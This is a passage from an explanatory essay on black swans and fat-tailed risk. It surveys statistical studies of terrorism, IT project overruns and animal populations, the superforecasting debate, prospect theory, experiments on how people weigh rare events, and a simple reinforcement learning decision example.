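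He later became more confident about the exponent. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) write that tail exponents can be estimated fairly quickly, and they recommend extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that models the largest observations. This is hard to reconcile with Taleb's 2008 claim that extreme value theory worked better on computers than in the world and had failed completely in the financial crisis. The 2020 paper still treats the average as impractical to estimate reliably. It proposes treating any variable with a tail exponent (α) of 2.5 or less as unforecastable in practice, and calculates that when α is about 1.13, an average needs 10^14 observations to be as reliable as an average of 30 observations from a bell curve.

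The shortage of data also weakens claims of safety more than claims of danger. One enormous loss is enough to rule out a thin tail, but a long period without one is only weak evidence against a fat tail. Taleb's textbook *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) argues that scholars need far more data to show that violence has fallen than to show that it has risen.

### The fourth quadrant

Whether an error in the tail matters depends on the payoff. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb classifies decisions by their type of payoff and by whether the tail is thin or fat. Some payoffs depend only on whether an event happens, as in a bet on an election. Others grow with the size of the event, as an investor's losses do. Statistics works well for both when tails are thin. Even with a fat tail, a yes-or-no bet is fairly safe, because the gambler loses the same stake however extreme the outcome.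 The danger lies in combining a fat tail with an open-ended payoff, which Taleb calls the fourth quadrant. He says that no model should be considered better than having none in that quadrant.

Taleb advises leaving the fourth quadrant by changing the payoff, since nobody can change the distribution. An investor who keeps 90 per cent of a portfolio in Treasury bills and puts 10 per cent into very risky assets cannot lose much more than 10 per cent, whatever the tail looks like. Where people cannot cap a loss, Taleb recommends redundancy, such as idle cash or spare capacity, which he compares to having two kidneys. Debt has the opposite effect, because an error that someone with savings would survive can ruin a borrower. He also warns against stress tests based on the worst past crisis, because in his data large losses in one year did not predict large losses in the next. In *Report on the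 Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects of the Office*, a statement to a committee of the US House of Representatives, he argued that a financial system has to become robust "organically, not through centralized risk management".

Caps on losses work less well for the insurers who sell them. Taleb concedes that an insurer can limit each claim and still face a total so large that the limit hardly matters. Robustness also does not remove the need for estimates. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo praise the Netherlands for building dykes to withstand extreme seas, including seas higher than any on record, but every additional metre costs money, and Dutch engineers choose the height by modelling the tail. Taleb's advice is most useful when protection is cheap or the loss would be irreversible. It gives little help in deciding how much to spend on each of several expensive protections.

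### Terrorist attacks

Researchers who call extreme events black swans, or test whether they are outliers, usually need a rule that a computer can apply. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were too large to fit the pattern of other terrorist attacks. Their database held 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007, and they set their threshold at the 2,749 deaths reported in New York. The next largest attack, the 2007 truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500 people.

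They removed the New York attack so that it could not influence the fit, then fitted a power law to attacks that killed at least ten people. They repeated the fit on 10,000 artificial records, each made by drawing attacks at random from the real record and putting each one back after it was drawn. This procedure, called the bootstrap, shows how much an estimate depends on which events happened to occur.

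The reported exponent of 2.4 describes the density of the distribution, so it is one higher than Taleb's α, which is 1.4. An attack that kills ten or more people then has a roughly 1 in 2,600 chance of killing 2,749 or more. When smaller attacks are included, the chance is about 1 in 37,000 per attack. Over 13,274 attacks, that gives a 30 per cent chance of at least one as deadly as the attack on New York.

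Other curves fitted the record about as well but gave different probabilities. A log-normal curve, whose tail eventually falls faster than any power law, gave 11 per cent. A power law with a variable starting point gave 35 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 18 to 67. Clauset and Woodard concluded that the attack was not a statistical outlier, and because every model gave it a substantial chance, that conclusion is much firmer than any single percentage.

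For 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard forecast a 4 to 12 per cent chance of another such attack if the world saw about 400 deadly attacks a year, 19 to 46 per cent with 2,000, and 64 to 94 per cent with 10,000. These forecasts assume that the sizes of attacks are independent and follow an unchanging distribution. Paddock (2013, *Editorial*) reported that discussants had questioned this assumption, and White (2013, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*) doubted that anyone should predict rare attacks from past history alone. Clauset and Woodard agree that the assumption would be foolish over very long periods, but they defend it for the decades they studied, partly because data from before the 2001 attacks gave a similar estimate.

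An analyst could therefore have calculated a sizeable chance of an attack that deadly beforehand. The calculation concerns only the number of deaths, so an analyst could not have used it to predict that hijackers would fly airliners into buildings.

### IT projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at the University of Oxford, has used the term "black swan" for extreme cost overruns. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, examined 1,471 IT projects. The average cost overrun was 27 per cent, but one project in six was a "Black Swan", with an average overrun of 200 per cent. The other five sixths therefore came in about 8 per cent under budget on average, so a manager who plans for a 27 per cent overrun is planning for a result typical of neither group.

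However, a one-in-six chance is the same as the chance of rolling a six on a die, so a manager who knows this figure should regard a severe overrun as an ordinary hazard. It would be a black swan in Taleb's sense only for someone who had wrongly ruled it out.

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compares estimated and actual costs for 4,677 IT projects, drawn from a sample of 5,392 completed between 2002 and 2014. The median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0, so a typical project met its budget, but the mean was 1.8. For projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the ratios fitted a power law with an exponent of 2.3 (1.3 in Taleb's convention), which implies a finite mean and an infinite variance. Under this power law, projects that reach twice their budget cost almost nine times their budget on average, and about 41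 per cent of them reach at least four times.

The overrun data passed two tests of fit to a power law and failed the same tests for a log-normal curve. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the tail arises because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a fault in one can force changes in others, which then force more. Their computer simulation of such chain reactions produced similar overruns. They found no statistically significant change in the size of overruns over the 13 years.

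The sample probably understates the danger, because only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached supplied data and abandoned projects were excluded. But the ratio of cost to budget is a poor measure of severity. The largest overrun, at 280 times the estimate, was on a small piece of customisation budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000. A large company could easily absorb that sum, but a 50 per cent overrun on a billion-dollar system might ruin it.

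### Animal populations

In a 2017 study, Sean Anderson and colleagues looked for extreme swings in 609 animal populations. They used counts from the Global Population Dynamics Database, the largest dataset available for the purpose, according to the University of Washington's *Black swan events strike animal populations* (2017). They fitted a model of population growth that allowed random yearly shocks to follow a Student t distribution. If the best fit had very few degrees of freedom, the population had experienced swings too large for a bell curve.

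Science News' *Improbable 'black swan' events can devastate animal populations* reports that about 4 per cent of 609 animal populations, or roughly 24, had extreme swings in size. Most of these swings were crashes, because the number of young born in a year is limited but any number of animals can die. One bird population crashed several times after harsh winters. Its last crash lasted two years, and recovery took three times longer than expected.

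In a 2017 letter, *Black-swan events*, Youngflesh and Lynch asked whether some of the crashes in animal counts reflected temporary emigration rather than deaths. If the animals had moved away for a season, the count would still be an outlier, but the population would have suffered much less. Anderson, Branch and colleagues discussed migration and growth rates in *Reply to Youngflesh and Lynch* (2017).

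This definition does not depend on anyone's expectations. An ecologist who had seen the bird population crash after two hard winters might expect another crash after the third, but it would still count as extreme under the model. De Marzo and colleagues (2022) use something closer to an expectation, comparing each event with the upper limit that earlier data would have suggested. By that rule, Lionel Messi's goals in the Spanish league are a black swan and the stock market crash of 1987 is only a grey one. But Taleb uses the 1987 crash as a standard example of a black swan, and a footballer's goals hardly meet his requirement of extreme impact.

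### Dragon-kings

In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009), the physicist Didier Sornette argues that some extreme events, which he calls dragon-kings, are too large even for a power law. The "king" refers to monarchs whose fortunes seem to lie beyond the power law that describes their subjects' wealth. Sornette thinks such events come from a mechanism that does not produce the smaller ones, such as self-amplifying feedback, and that this mechanism may give warning signs.

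A simple test for a dragon-king compares the largest event with the second largest. If sizes follow a power law with tail exponent α, the chance that the largest is at least *r* times the second is *r*^−α. The attack on New York killed about 5.5 times as many people as the one in Sinjar. With α at 1.4, a gap at least that large appears about 9 per cent of the time. This is above the usual 5 per cent threshold, so the attack would not qualify as a dragon-king, although it looks like one on a graph. With α at 3, the same gap would appear about 0.6 per cent of the time, so the result depends on estimating α correctly from the rest of the tail.

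Pisarenko and Sornette designed more elaborate tests, the U-test and the DK-test, which can identify even a single dragon-king (*Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions*, 2011). Janczura and Weron offer a simpler test for natural disasters, financial crashes and spikes in electricity prices (*Black swans or dragon kings*, 2011). They use "black swan" for an extreme event that fits the power law, whereas Barth and Schreft deny that an event in the tail of a known distribution can be a black swan.

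A point above the fitted line can also mean that the line is wrong. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that projects costing more than ten times their estimate were more common than the power law predicted. These projects could be dragon-kings, but the researchers took them as a sign that the far tail is even fatter than the fitted curve. A few dozen extreme cases will rarely settle which explanation is right. In *Dragon-kings*, Sornette and Ouillon (2012) see clear evidence of dragon-kings in many systems, though they call the field very delicate and difficult because data are scarce. The review *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) calls some of the evidence inconclusive and says that researchers still disagree about earthquakes.

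Sornette and Taleb also disagree about whether these events can be predicted. Sornette and Anders Johansen looked for oscillations that speed up as a breaking point approaches, first in materials under stress and then in financial bubbles. Taleb holds that financial risks of this kind cannot be measured in any predictive way. A test of event sizes cannot settle the disagreement, because it identifies a dragon-king only after it has happened. To show that prediction works, Sornette needs a record of warnings issued in advance, including false alarms.

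There is some evidence that events larger than any on record can sometimes be predicted. Bray and Wang (2020), in *Forecasting unprecedented ecological fluctuations*, used regularities in how species' numbers vary to predict extremes beyond the historical range for marine plankton, shellfish and forest trees. They had long records of frequent measurements for each system, which historians of financial crises lack.

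### Do good yes-or-no forecasts help?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a programme that found and trained unusually accurate forecasters, known as "superforecasters". Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo called superforecasting a "masquerade". They objected to using forecasting tournaments to estimate the chances of extreme outcomes, because a forecaster can be right about whether something will happen and still know little about how bad it will be.

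Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, gives the example of a trader who says the market will probably rise but has bet on a fall. If there is a 70 per cent chance of a 1 per cent rise and a 30 per cent chance of a 10 per cent fall, the average outcome is a fall of 2.3 per cent, so the trader's bet is sensible.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, state the general point with a formula. Let *P*(*K*) be the chance that a loss exceeds *K*, and *G*(*K*) the part of the expected loss that comes from such cases. Then

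*G*(*K*) = *K* × *P*(*K*) + the integral of *P*(*x*) from *K* to infinity.

The first term counts every loss beyond *K* as exactly *K*, and the integral adds the excess. Under a bell curve, the integral is negligible by comparison when *K* is far into the tail. Under a power law with α above 1, the total is α/(α − 1) times the first term. If a loss of more than $1 million has a 1 per cent chance, the first term is $10,000. The total is $20,000 when α is 2 and about $77,000 when α is 1.15, although the yes-or-no forecast is the same in both cases.

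Probability and expected loss can move in opposite directions. Replacing the bell curve with a t distribution of the same variance makes a loss beyond two standard deviations 11 per cent less likely, but raises the expected loss from such cases by 18 per cent. Taleb and colleagues add that a small error in a probability can correspond to a huge error in the size of the loss. When the tail exponent α is 0.5, halving the probability quadruples the corresponding loss. They put α for pandemics and wars well below 1.

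In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply that the tournaments never aimed to estimate tails. US intelligence agencies wanted better answers to questions that events would soon settle, such as whether the Syrian government would fall in 2013. The organisers chose questions about events they thought had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of happening. They scored forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Over four years and more than 400 questions, the superforecasters' average scores were 25 to 70 per cent lower (better) than those of a control group, rival teams and a market of analysts with access to secret information.

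Tetlock and colleagues distinguish between how well forecasters tell real threats from false ones and when they choose to raise an alarm. They roughly estimate that, if each group caught half of the real events, superforecasters would raise false alarms in 16 per cent of cases where no event occurred, and ordinary forecasters in 31 per cent. Someone who fears catastrophe can reasonably accept more false alarms, but still benefits from better forecasters.

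Tetlock and colleagues also argue that precaution depends on probabilities that people leave unstated. No government can guard against every catastrophe that someone can describe, such as one caused by genetically modified crops or a particle accelerator. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo limit their precautions to systemic risks from processes that multiply, as epidemics do, but officials would still have to choose among those risks. Tetlock and colleagues ask whether a US president would have acted differently in late 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic the following year had risen from 1 to 10 per cent.

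Taleb and colleagues ask in return what anyone would do differently if the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea rose from 15 to 17 per cent. Both examples are fair, because a tenfold change could justify buying masks and ventilators, while a change of two percentage points might alter nothing.

Taleb and colleagues are right that a probability cannot replace an estimate of size, but they overstate the point when they write that skill at predicting *P*(*K*) "provides no information" on *G*(*K*). The expected loss equals the probability multiplied by the average size of the losses beyond *K*. If that average is finite and stays the same, doubling the probability doubles the expected loss. Under the power law in Clauset and Woodard's forecasts, for example, the chance of another attack on the scale of New York rises from 12 to 94 per cent as the yearly number of attacks rises from 400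 to 10,000. A good forecast of the number of attacks, an ordinary quantity, would therefore provide a lot of information about the risk of an extreme attack.

Tetlock and colleagues have less evidence for rare events. They expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and admit that nobody knew how rare an event had to be before the methods stopped helping. Testing a forecast that an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year could take centuries, unless researchers can pool many such forecasts.

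### Changing worlds and surprised observers

A stationary process, one whose statistical properties don't change over time, can have a fat tail. If every day's loss were drawn from the same t distribution, five-standard-deviation losses would occur about once in 620 days. The IT projects may be a real example, since their overruns had a fat tail and showed no significant trend over 13 years.

Changing conditions can produce a similar record even if no single period has a fat tail. Suppose daily losses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for nine calm years and 5 for one turbulent year. Over all ten years, the standard deviation is about 1.84, and losses more than five times that size occur about once in 300 days. An analyst who ignored the dates would see a fat tail. The dates help here because all the large losses fall in one year, but a record with only one or two extreme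 events provides little evidence for telling a fat tail from a change in conditions.

The sizes and dates of events also don't show who was surprised. Two traders could suffer the same five-standard-deviation loss on the same day. One used the bell curve and expected such a loss once every 14,000 years. The other used the t distribution, expected one every two or three years, and kept enough cash to cover it. Their price records would be identical, so a historian would need the forecasts they wrote down and the bets they made beforehand to tell which of them had met a black swan.

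## Experiments on how people judge rare events

Psychologists can study what people expect before an event by setting the odds in a laboratory and watching how people bet. Their results seem to conflict. People who read that a loss has a small probability tend to act as if it were more likely than stated, while people who learn about the same loss through trial and error tend to act as if it were less likely than it is.

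### Prospect theory

A gamble's expected value is the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman first published in 1979, describes how people's choices depart from expected value. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) gave the theory its standard mathematical form.

The *value function* turns an objective gain or loss into its felt size:

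*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for a gain of *x*

*v*(−*x*) = −2.25 × *x*^0.88 for a loss of *x*

Because the exponent is below 1, each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before, so a loss of $2,000 feels about 1.84 times as bad as a loss of $1,000. The multiplier of 2.25 represents *loss aversion*, people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. When Tversky and Kahneman offered students an even chance of losing $100 or winning some larger sum, the median student wanted a prize of at least $202.

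The second part, *probability weighting*, replaces each probability *p* with a decision weight:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^δ / [*p*^δ + (1 − *p*)^δ]^(1/δ)

The estimate of δ was 0.69 for losses. The same formula with 0.61 applies to gains. For a gamble with a single possible loss, it gives these weights:

| Stated chance of the loss | Decision weight |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 17.0% |
| 50% | 45.4% |
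| 90% | 77.5% |

If a gamble has several possible losses, the theory applies the curve to the chance of losing at least as much as each one. The weight of each loss is the curve's value for that chance minus its value for the chance of losing more.

These numbers come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each attended three one-hour sessions for a flat fee of $25. On a computer, they chose between a gamble and each of a series of sure amounts. The parameters are medians of estimates made separately for each student. Twenty-two students showed the full pattern the theory predicts: they took risks when gains were unlikely or losses were likely, and avoided risks when gains were likely or losses were unlikely. This helps explain why the same person may buy both a lottery ticket and an insurance policy.

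### Insuring against a 1 per cent loss

Suppose someone has a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 and can remove the risk by paying a premium of 15. The expected loss is 10, so a person who cared only about expected value would refuse.

Under prospect theory, paying the premium has a value of −2.25 × 15^0.88, or about −24.4. Losing 1,000 has a value of about −982, and its 1 per cent chance gets a weight of about 0.04, so keeping the risk has a value of about −39.0. The person therefore buys the insurance, and would pay up to about 25.50.

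Loss aversion does not affect this result, because the premium and the possible loss are both losses and the factor of 2.25 cancels. The curvature of the value function makes insurance less attractive. If the person gave the 1 per cent chance a weight of exactly 1 per cent, they would pay at most about 5.34. They buy insurance only because they give the small probability extra weight.

That extra weight is also the least certain part of the model. Tversky and Kahneman found that their formula fitted well for probabilities between 5 and 95 per cent, but they warned that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. Their students did face a few 1 per cent risks. The median student treated a 1 per cent chance of losing $200 as equivalent to a sure loss of $3, and a 1 per cent chance of losing $400 as equivalent to a sure loss of $14, while the formula gives $5.11 and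 $10.22. Scaled up to a loss of 1,000, the students' answers imply maximum premiums of 15 and 35, so someone who behaved like the median student facing the smaller loss would be indifferent to the insurance on offer.

Lee and colleagues define a black swan using curves of this kind, so the uncertainty at very small probabilities affects their definition as well as insurance.

### Described risks and experienced risks

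Most people take risks without ever seeing the odds. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about 1 child in 14,000. Parents can read that figure on a website. A doctor knows it too, but also remembers many vaccinations without a seizure. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93 per cent chance of never having seen a seizure from the vaccine.

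Hertwig and colleagues tested whether people choose differently when they read about gambles than when they learn about them by sampling outcomes. Each of 100 students at the Technion in Haifa faced three of six choice problems, which involved gambles with small real payments. Half the students read a description of each gamble. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked, seeing one random outcome per press, before choosing the one that would decide their pay.

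One problem gave students a choice between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 36 per cent took the gamble, compared with 72 per cent of those who learned by pressing buttons. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if the button-pressers gave rare outcomes less weight. Researchers call this difference the *description–experience gap*.

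Later studies found a smaller gap. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) compared the choices of 4,400 people who learned from experience, drawn from 80 data sets, with those of 2,208 people who read descriptions. The average gap was 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. When people chose between a gamble and a sure amount, as in the insurance example, the gap averaged about 20 points and was larger when the rare outcome was rarer. When both options were gambles, it nearly disappeared by one measure and shrank considerably by the other.

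Choices based on description and experience can differ even when no outcome is rare. Ludvig and Spetch (2011), in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, gave people gambles with two equally likely outcomes. When gambles are described, people usually take more risks to avoid losses than to win gains. This pattern reversed when Ludvig and Spetch's participants learned from experience. A difference between described and experienced choices is therefore not enough to show that people misjudge rare events in particular.

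### Events missing from the sample

The simplest explanation is that people stop sampling before they have seen the rare outcome. In the Haifa experiment, students pressed the buttons a median of 15 times per problem, or about seven times for each option. With seven draws, the chance of never seeing an outcome is 48 per cent if its probability is 10 per cent, and 93 per cent if its probability is 1 per cent. In one problem, 18 of the 25 students never saw the rare prize of 32 points. Wulff and colleagues found that people had missed at least one possible outcome in 36 per cent of cases.

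Small samples lead most people to underestimate a rare event and a few to overestimate it. If 1,000 people each draw seven times from a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of a loss, about 932 never see the loss and have no evidence that it exists. The other 68 see it in at least one of their seven draws, so it looks far more common to them than it is. The average observed frequency across all 1,000 people is still correct.

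The outcomes the students drew had a large effect on their choices. In the problem with the 10 per cent chance of losing 32 points, 12 students had drawn the loss less than 10 per cent of the time, and all 12 took the gamble. Of the 13 who had drawn it more often than that, six took it. Like the people who never drew the black ball from an unchanging urn, a student who saw only zeros and then lost 32 points would be surprised by an event that had been possible all along.

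Wulff and colleagues found that people often chose sensibly given what they had seen. People who had missed at least one outcome typically picked the option with the better observed average 89 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for those who had seen every outcome. People may also favour small samples because they make choices look easier. The median difference between the observed averages of two options was about 40 per cent of the larger average, compared with 19 per cent between the expected values shown to people who read descriptions of the options.

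### Recent draws

People may also give more weight to what they saw last. A rare event probably did not happen in the last few draws, so people who rely on them will tend to ignore it. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws into an early half and a late half and used the average payoffs in each half to predict the final choice. The averages from the early half predicted 59 per cent of choices correctly, and those from the late half predicted 75 per cent.

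Wulff and colleagues found this effect when people decided for themselves when to stop, but not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. This counts against an explanation based on fading memory, because the fixed sequences were longer on average, so people should have forgotten more of the early draws.

The pattern could instead come from how people decide when to stop. If someone keeps drawing until one option looks clearly better and then chooses it, the last draws will tend to favour that option because they prompted the person to stop, even if the person weighs every draw equally. Wulff and colleagues showed by simulation that such stopping rules can produce the pattern, but they did not consider the question settled.

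### Weight given to events already seen

Researchers still disagree about whether people underweight rare events even when they have seen those events occur at their true rate. In 2006, Fox and Hadar suggested that sampling error explained the gap between choices based on experience and choices based on descriptions. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argued that sampling error does not fully explain the underweighting.

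Wulff and colleagues tested this by selecting 3,681 cases in which the frequencies people had seen were within a tenth of the true probabilities. Readers and samplers then had nearly the same information, but their choices still differed in the usual direction. The gap appeared in five of the six problems that had enough cases to examine separately. Sampling error therefore explains a large part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

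Attempts to measure the weights directly have given contradictory results. Of the analyses Wulff and colleagues reviewed, 12 reported that people underweighted rare events learned from experience and 14 reported that they overweighted them. *The reversed description-experience gap* (Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues, 2016) reports two reanalyses and three new experiments in which the usual gap reversed once the researchers controlled for sampling biases.

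These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. *Experience and rationality under risk* (2020) points out that the original gap concerned people's choices and did not require any particular weighting curve. Suppose a loss has a 10 per cent probability but appears in only 5 per cent of someone's draws. If that person gives it a weight of 8 per cent, they have overweighted it relative to what they saw but underweighted it relative to its true probability.

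Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023), in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, reduced the chance that anyone would miss the rare event. They recruited 250 students and analysed the choices of 241. Each student made 288 choices between pictures of doors and saw the result behind both doors after every choice. In one pair, one door gave a sure loss of 4 points and the other a 10 per cent chance of losing 40, the worst outcome in the task. In the second half of the experiment, students chose that gamble 79 per cent of the time, even though they had already had many opportunities to see the large loss.

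Another group chose between a sure 36 points and a gamble that paid 40 points nine times in ten and nothing otherwise. They took the gamble 91 per cent of the time. The rare outcome was worse than the sure one in both groups, but it was extreme only in the first. Mason and colleagues concluded that people give extra weight to extreme outcomes, but not enough to offset their neglect of rare ones.

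They reproduced the general pattern with a simulated person who recalls three past outcomes at random and picks the option with the better average. A random sample of three outcomes misses a one-in-ten loss 73 per cent of the time, so the gamble often appears to carry no risk of loss. The simulation matched the students' behaviour more closely when it was slightly more likely to recall extreme outcomes. On this account, a person can know that a loss sometimes happens but not think of it when choosing.

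### Mistaken beliefs and preferences

Choices alone don't show whether people misjudge a probability or judge it correctly but give it unusual weight. Tversky and Kahneman's students could read the probabilities on the screen, so a decision weight of 4 per cent for a loss with a 1 per cent chance measures how much the possible loss influenced their choice, not how likely they thought it was.

Suppose two people buy the insurance for 15. One believes that the chance of the loss is 4 per cent and wants to minimise the expected cost. The other accepts that it is 1 per cent but still wants protection, as prospect theory predicts. If an actuary shows them convincing records that the chance is 1 per cent, the first should correct the mistaken belief and cancel the policy, while the second has learned nothing new. Whether the second has made a mistake depends on whether people ought to follow expected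 value, and researchers cannot settle that by experiment.

In Mason and colleagues' experiment, each sure amount equalled the expected value of its gamble, so students who gambled did not lose points on average by doing so. Their choices followed a consistent pattern, but they don't show that the students thought the large loss was impossible or that they would have been better off choosing the sure loss.

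Evidence that people hold mistaken beliefs about rare events bears more directly on black swans than evidence that they give such events unusual weight in decisions, because Taleb's first attribute concerns expectations. Someone who gambles despite knowing there is a 10 per cent chance of a loss may regret losing but should not be astonished, whereas someone who has never seen the loss and believes it cannot happen will be.

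Wulff and colleagues report that limited evidence suggests people, when asked, estimate the frequencies they have seen reasonably well, at least when researchers combine many people's estimates. If so, people's main mistake is to treat a small sample as a reliable guide to what can happen.

### Rats, mice and "Black Swans"

In some recent experiments, "black swan" means a rare and extreme loss. In *Specific Sensitivity to Rare and Extreme Events*, a Marseille study revised after peer review at the journal eLife, 20 rats chose among four options that could deliver sugar pellets or time-outs. One option occasionally produced a "Jackpot" of 80 pellets, one occasionally produced a "Black Swan", an extremely long time-out, one could produce both, and one neither. The rats avoided Black Swans almost completely but sought Jackpots only some of the time.

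This looks like the opposite of the neglect found in people who learn from experience. It also differs from a 1991 study of bumblebees that Hertwig and colleagues cite, which found that the bees responded to rare food outcomes as if they were even rarer. But a reviewer of the rat study raised several objections that make its result hard to interpret:

- The options with extreme outcomes also had other large, less rare outcomes and a greater spread of results. The rats may have been responding to those.
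- During training, the researchers found out which holes the rats preferred, then assigned the two favourite holes to the options without Black Swans. The rats may simply have kept using the holes they liked.
- Four of the rats met a Black Swan only once.
- The study treats a time-out as a loss, but waiting and losing food may not be comparable.

In reply to an earlier round of comments, the researchers said that all the rats had experienced the extreme outcomes during a long training period, and that incomplete learning would not explain why the rats consistently avoided Black Swans but did not consistently seek Jackpots. The reply does not address the rats' preference for particular holes. Repeating the experiment with the options assigned to holes at random would settle whether that preference affected the results.

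The Marseille group has also tested people on the task. According to a conference abstract, *Coping with Rare and Extreme Events* (2026), the extreme outcomes had a probability below 2 per cent. One version relied on training, and another gave a partial description of the outcomes. In both, people strongly avoided Black Swans and moderately sought Jackpots. After a Black Swan, they avoided risky options as if another were coming, much as Taleb's traders braced for a second October crash. After a Jackpot, most also moved to safer options, as if another were unlikely.

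According to the abstract, both reactions are consistent with a gambling fallacy. But they imply opposite beliefs about whether a rare event makes a repeat more or less likely. A simpler possible explanation is that any extreme outcome makes people more cautious for a while. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need to ask participants what they expected to happen next.

A mouse study, *Posterior parietal cortex mediates rarity-induced decision bias*, found that rare rewards influenced later choices more than common ones did, and that this influence grew as the rewards became rarer. Rare punishments had a significant effect of this kind when they made up 10 or 5 per cent of trials, but not at 20 per cent. These results need not contradict people's neglect of rare events. A rare event can strongly affect the choices just after it and still have little influence over a long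 series, because most choices do not come soon after it.

*When jackpot misleads* (2025) questions whether underweighting describes how people treat large rare gains. In a task with two options, people's choices of the one with a large but rare reward did not respond to its expected value and instead reflected a bias in how they sampled it. A single weight for a rare event would not capture this behaviour.

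In these experiments, "Black Swan" refers to the size and frequency of an outcome, which need not be a black swan in Taleb's sense. The first extreme time-out may be outside a rat's expectations, but later ones are not if the rat has learned that they happen. A loss that participants have read about in the instructions is within their expectations.

### Small stakes and catastrophes

The largest loss in the Haifa experiment was 32 points, worth 64 cents. Larger stakes have not removed the extra weight that people give to small probabilities when these are described to them. Tversky and Kahneman discuss an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata in Beijing, in which students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Even at the highest stakes, the students valued a 5 per cent chance of a prize at about three times its expected value. But all of those gambles offered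 prizes, so no participant risked a large loss.

Experiments also use probabilities much higher than those of most catastrophes. Many studies call an outcome rare when it has a 10 or 20 per cent chance. A participant would have to draw about 6,900 times to have an even chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 event. Little evidence supports extending Tversky and Kahneman's formula to such events, because it fitted the data well only above 5 per cent. The formula gives a one-in-a-million loss a weight about 72 times its stated probability, but people may ignore a risk that small.

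The effect of small samples carries over better to catastrophes because it follows from arithmetic. A town that floods on average once in 200 years has an 86 per cent chance of no flood in any 30-year period, however much damage a flood would do. Laboratory studies also show that people often stop looking early and base their choices on what they happened to see, but the studies cannot show how much harder people would look if their lives were at stake.

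The standard tasks also leave out much of what people know outside the laboratory. In *The future of decisions from experience*, Olschewski and colleagues (2023) describe the usual task as a repeated choice between two options with numbers for feedback. They think this design probably became common because researchers wanted a close comparison with described gambles. In life, people often learn about a risk from both description and experience. In *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, Hertwig and Wulff (2021) call both powerful but imperfect teachers of risks such as pandemics. A family on a flood plain may have read the official warning and also lived there for 30 dry years. An experiment that provides only one of these cannot show which will decide whether the family buys insurance.

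## Models in which the world changes or was never fully imagined

In the laboratory experiments, rare losses caught people unprepared even though the odds stayed fixed. Lee and colleagues describe a standard view, which they consider incomplete, that black swans arise from environments that change over time. Other theorists have studied a harder case, in which the event was missing from the decision-maker's list of possibilities.

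### A decision problem with fixed rules

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Its usual model of the world is the *Markov decision process*. Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, build it from five parts:

- a set of *states*, the situations the decision-maker can be in
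- a set of *actions*
- *transition probabilities*, written *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), which give the chance of moving to state *s*′ after taking action *a* in state *s*
- *rewards*, written *r*(*s*, *a*), which may be negative
- a *discount factor* γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less

"Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for what happens next. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and its *expected return* is the average total discounted reward from following it.

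Suppose a fishing boat is either seaworthy or damaged, and its captain makes one choice a day.

| State | Action | Reward | State the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaworthy | Fish in the bay | 6 | Seaworthy |
| Seaworthy | Fish in the open sea | 10 | Seaworthy (99%) or damaged (1%) |
| Damaged | Repair | −100 | Seaworthy |

With γ at 0.9, the policy of always fishing in the bay has an expected return of 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 and so on, which adds up to 60. For the policy of going to the open sea whenever the boat is seaworthy, the expected return *V* must satisfy

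*V* = 10 + 0.9 × [0.99 × *V* + 0.01 × (−100 + 0.9 × *V*)].

The solution is about 90, so the captain should choose the open sea. This holds as long as the daily chance of damage is below about 4.2 per cent.

### After the rules change

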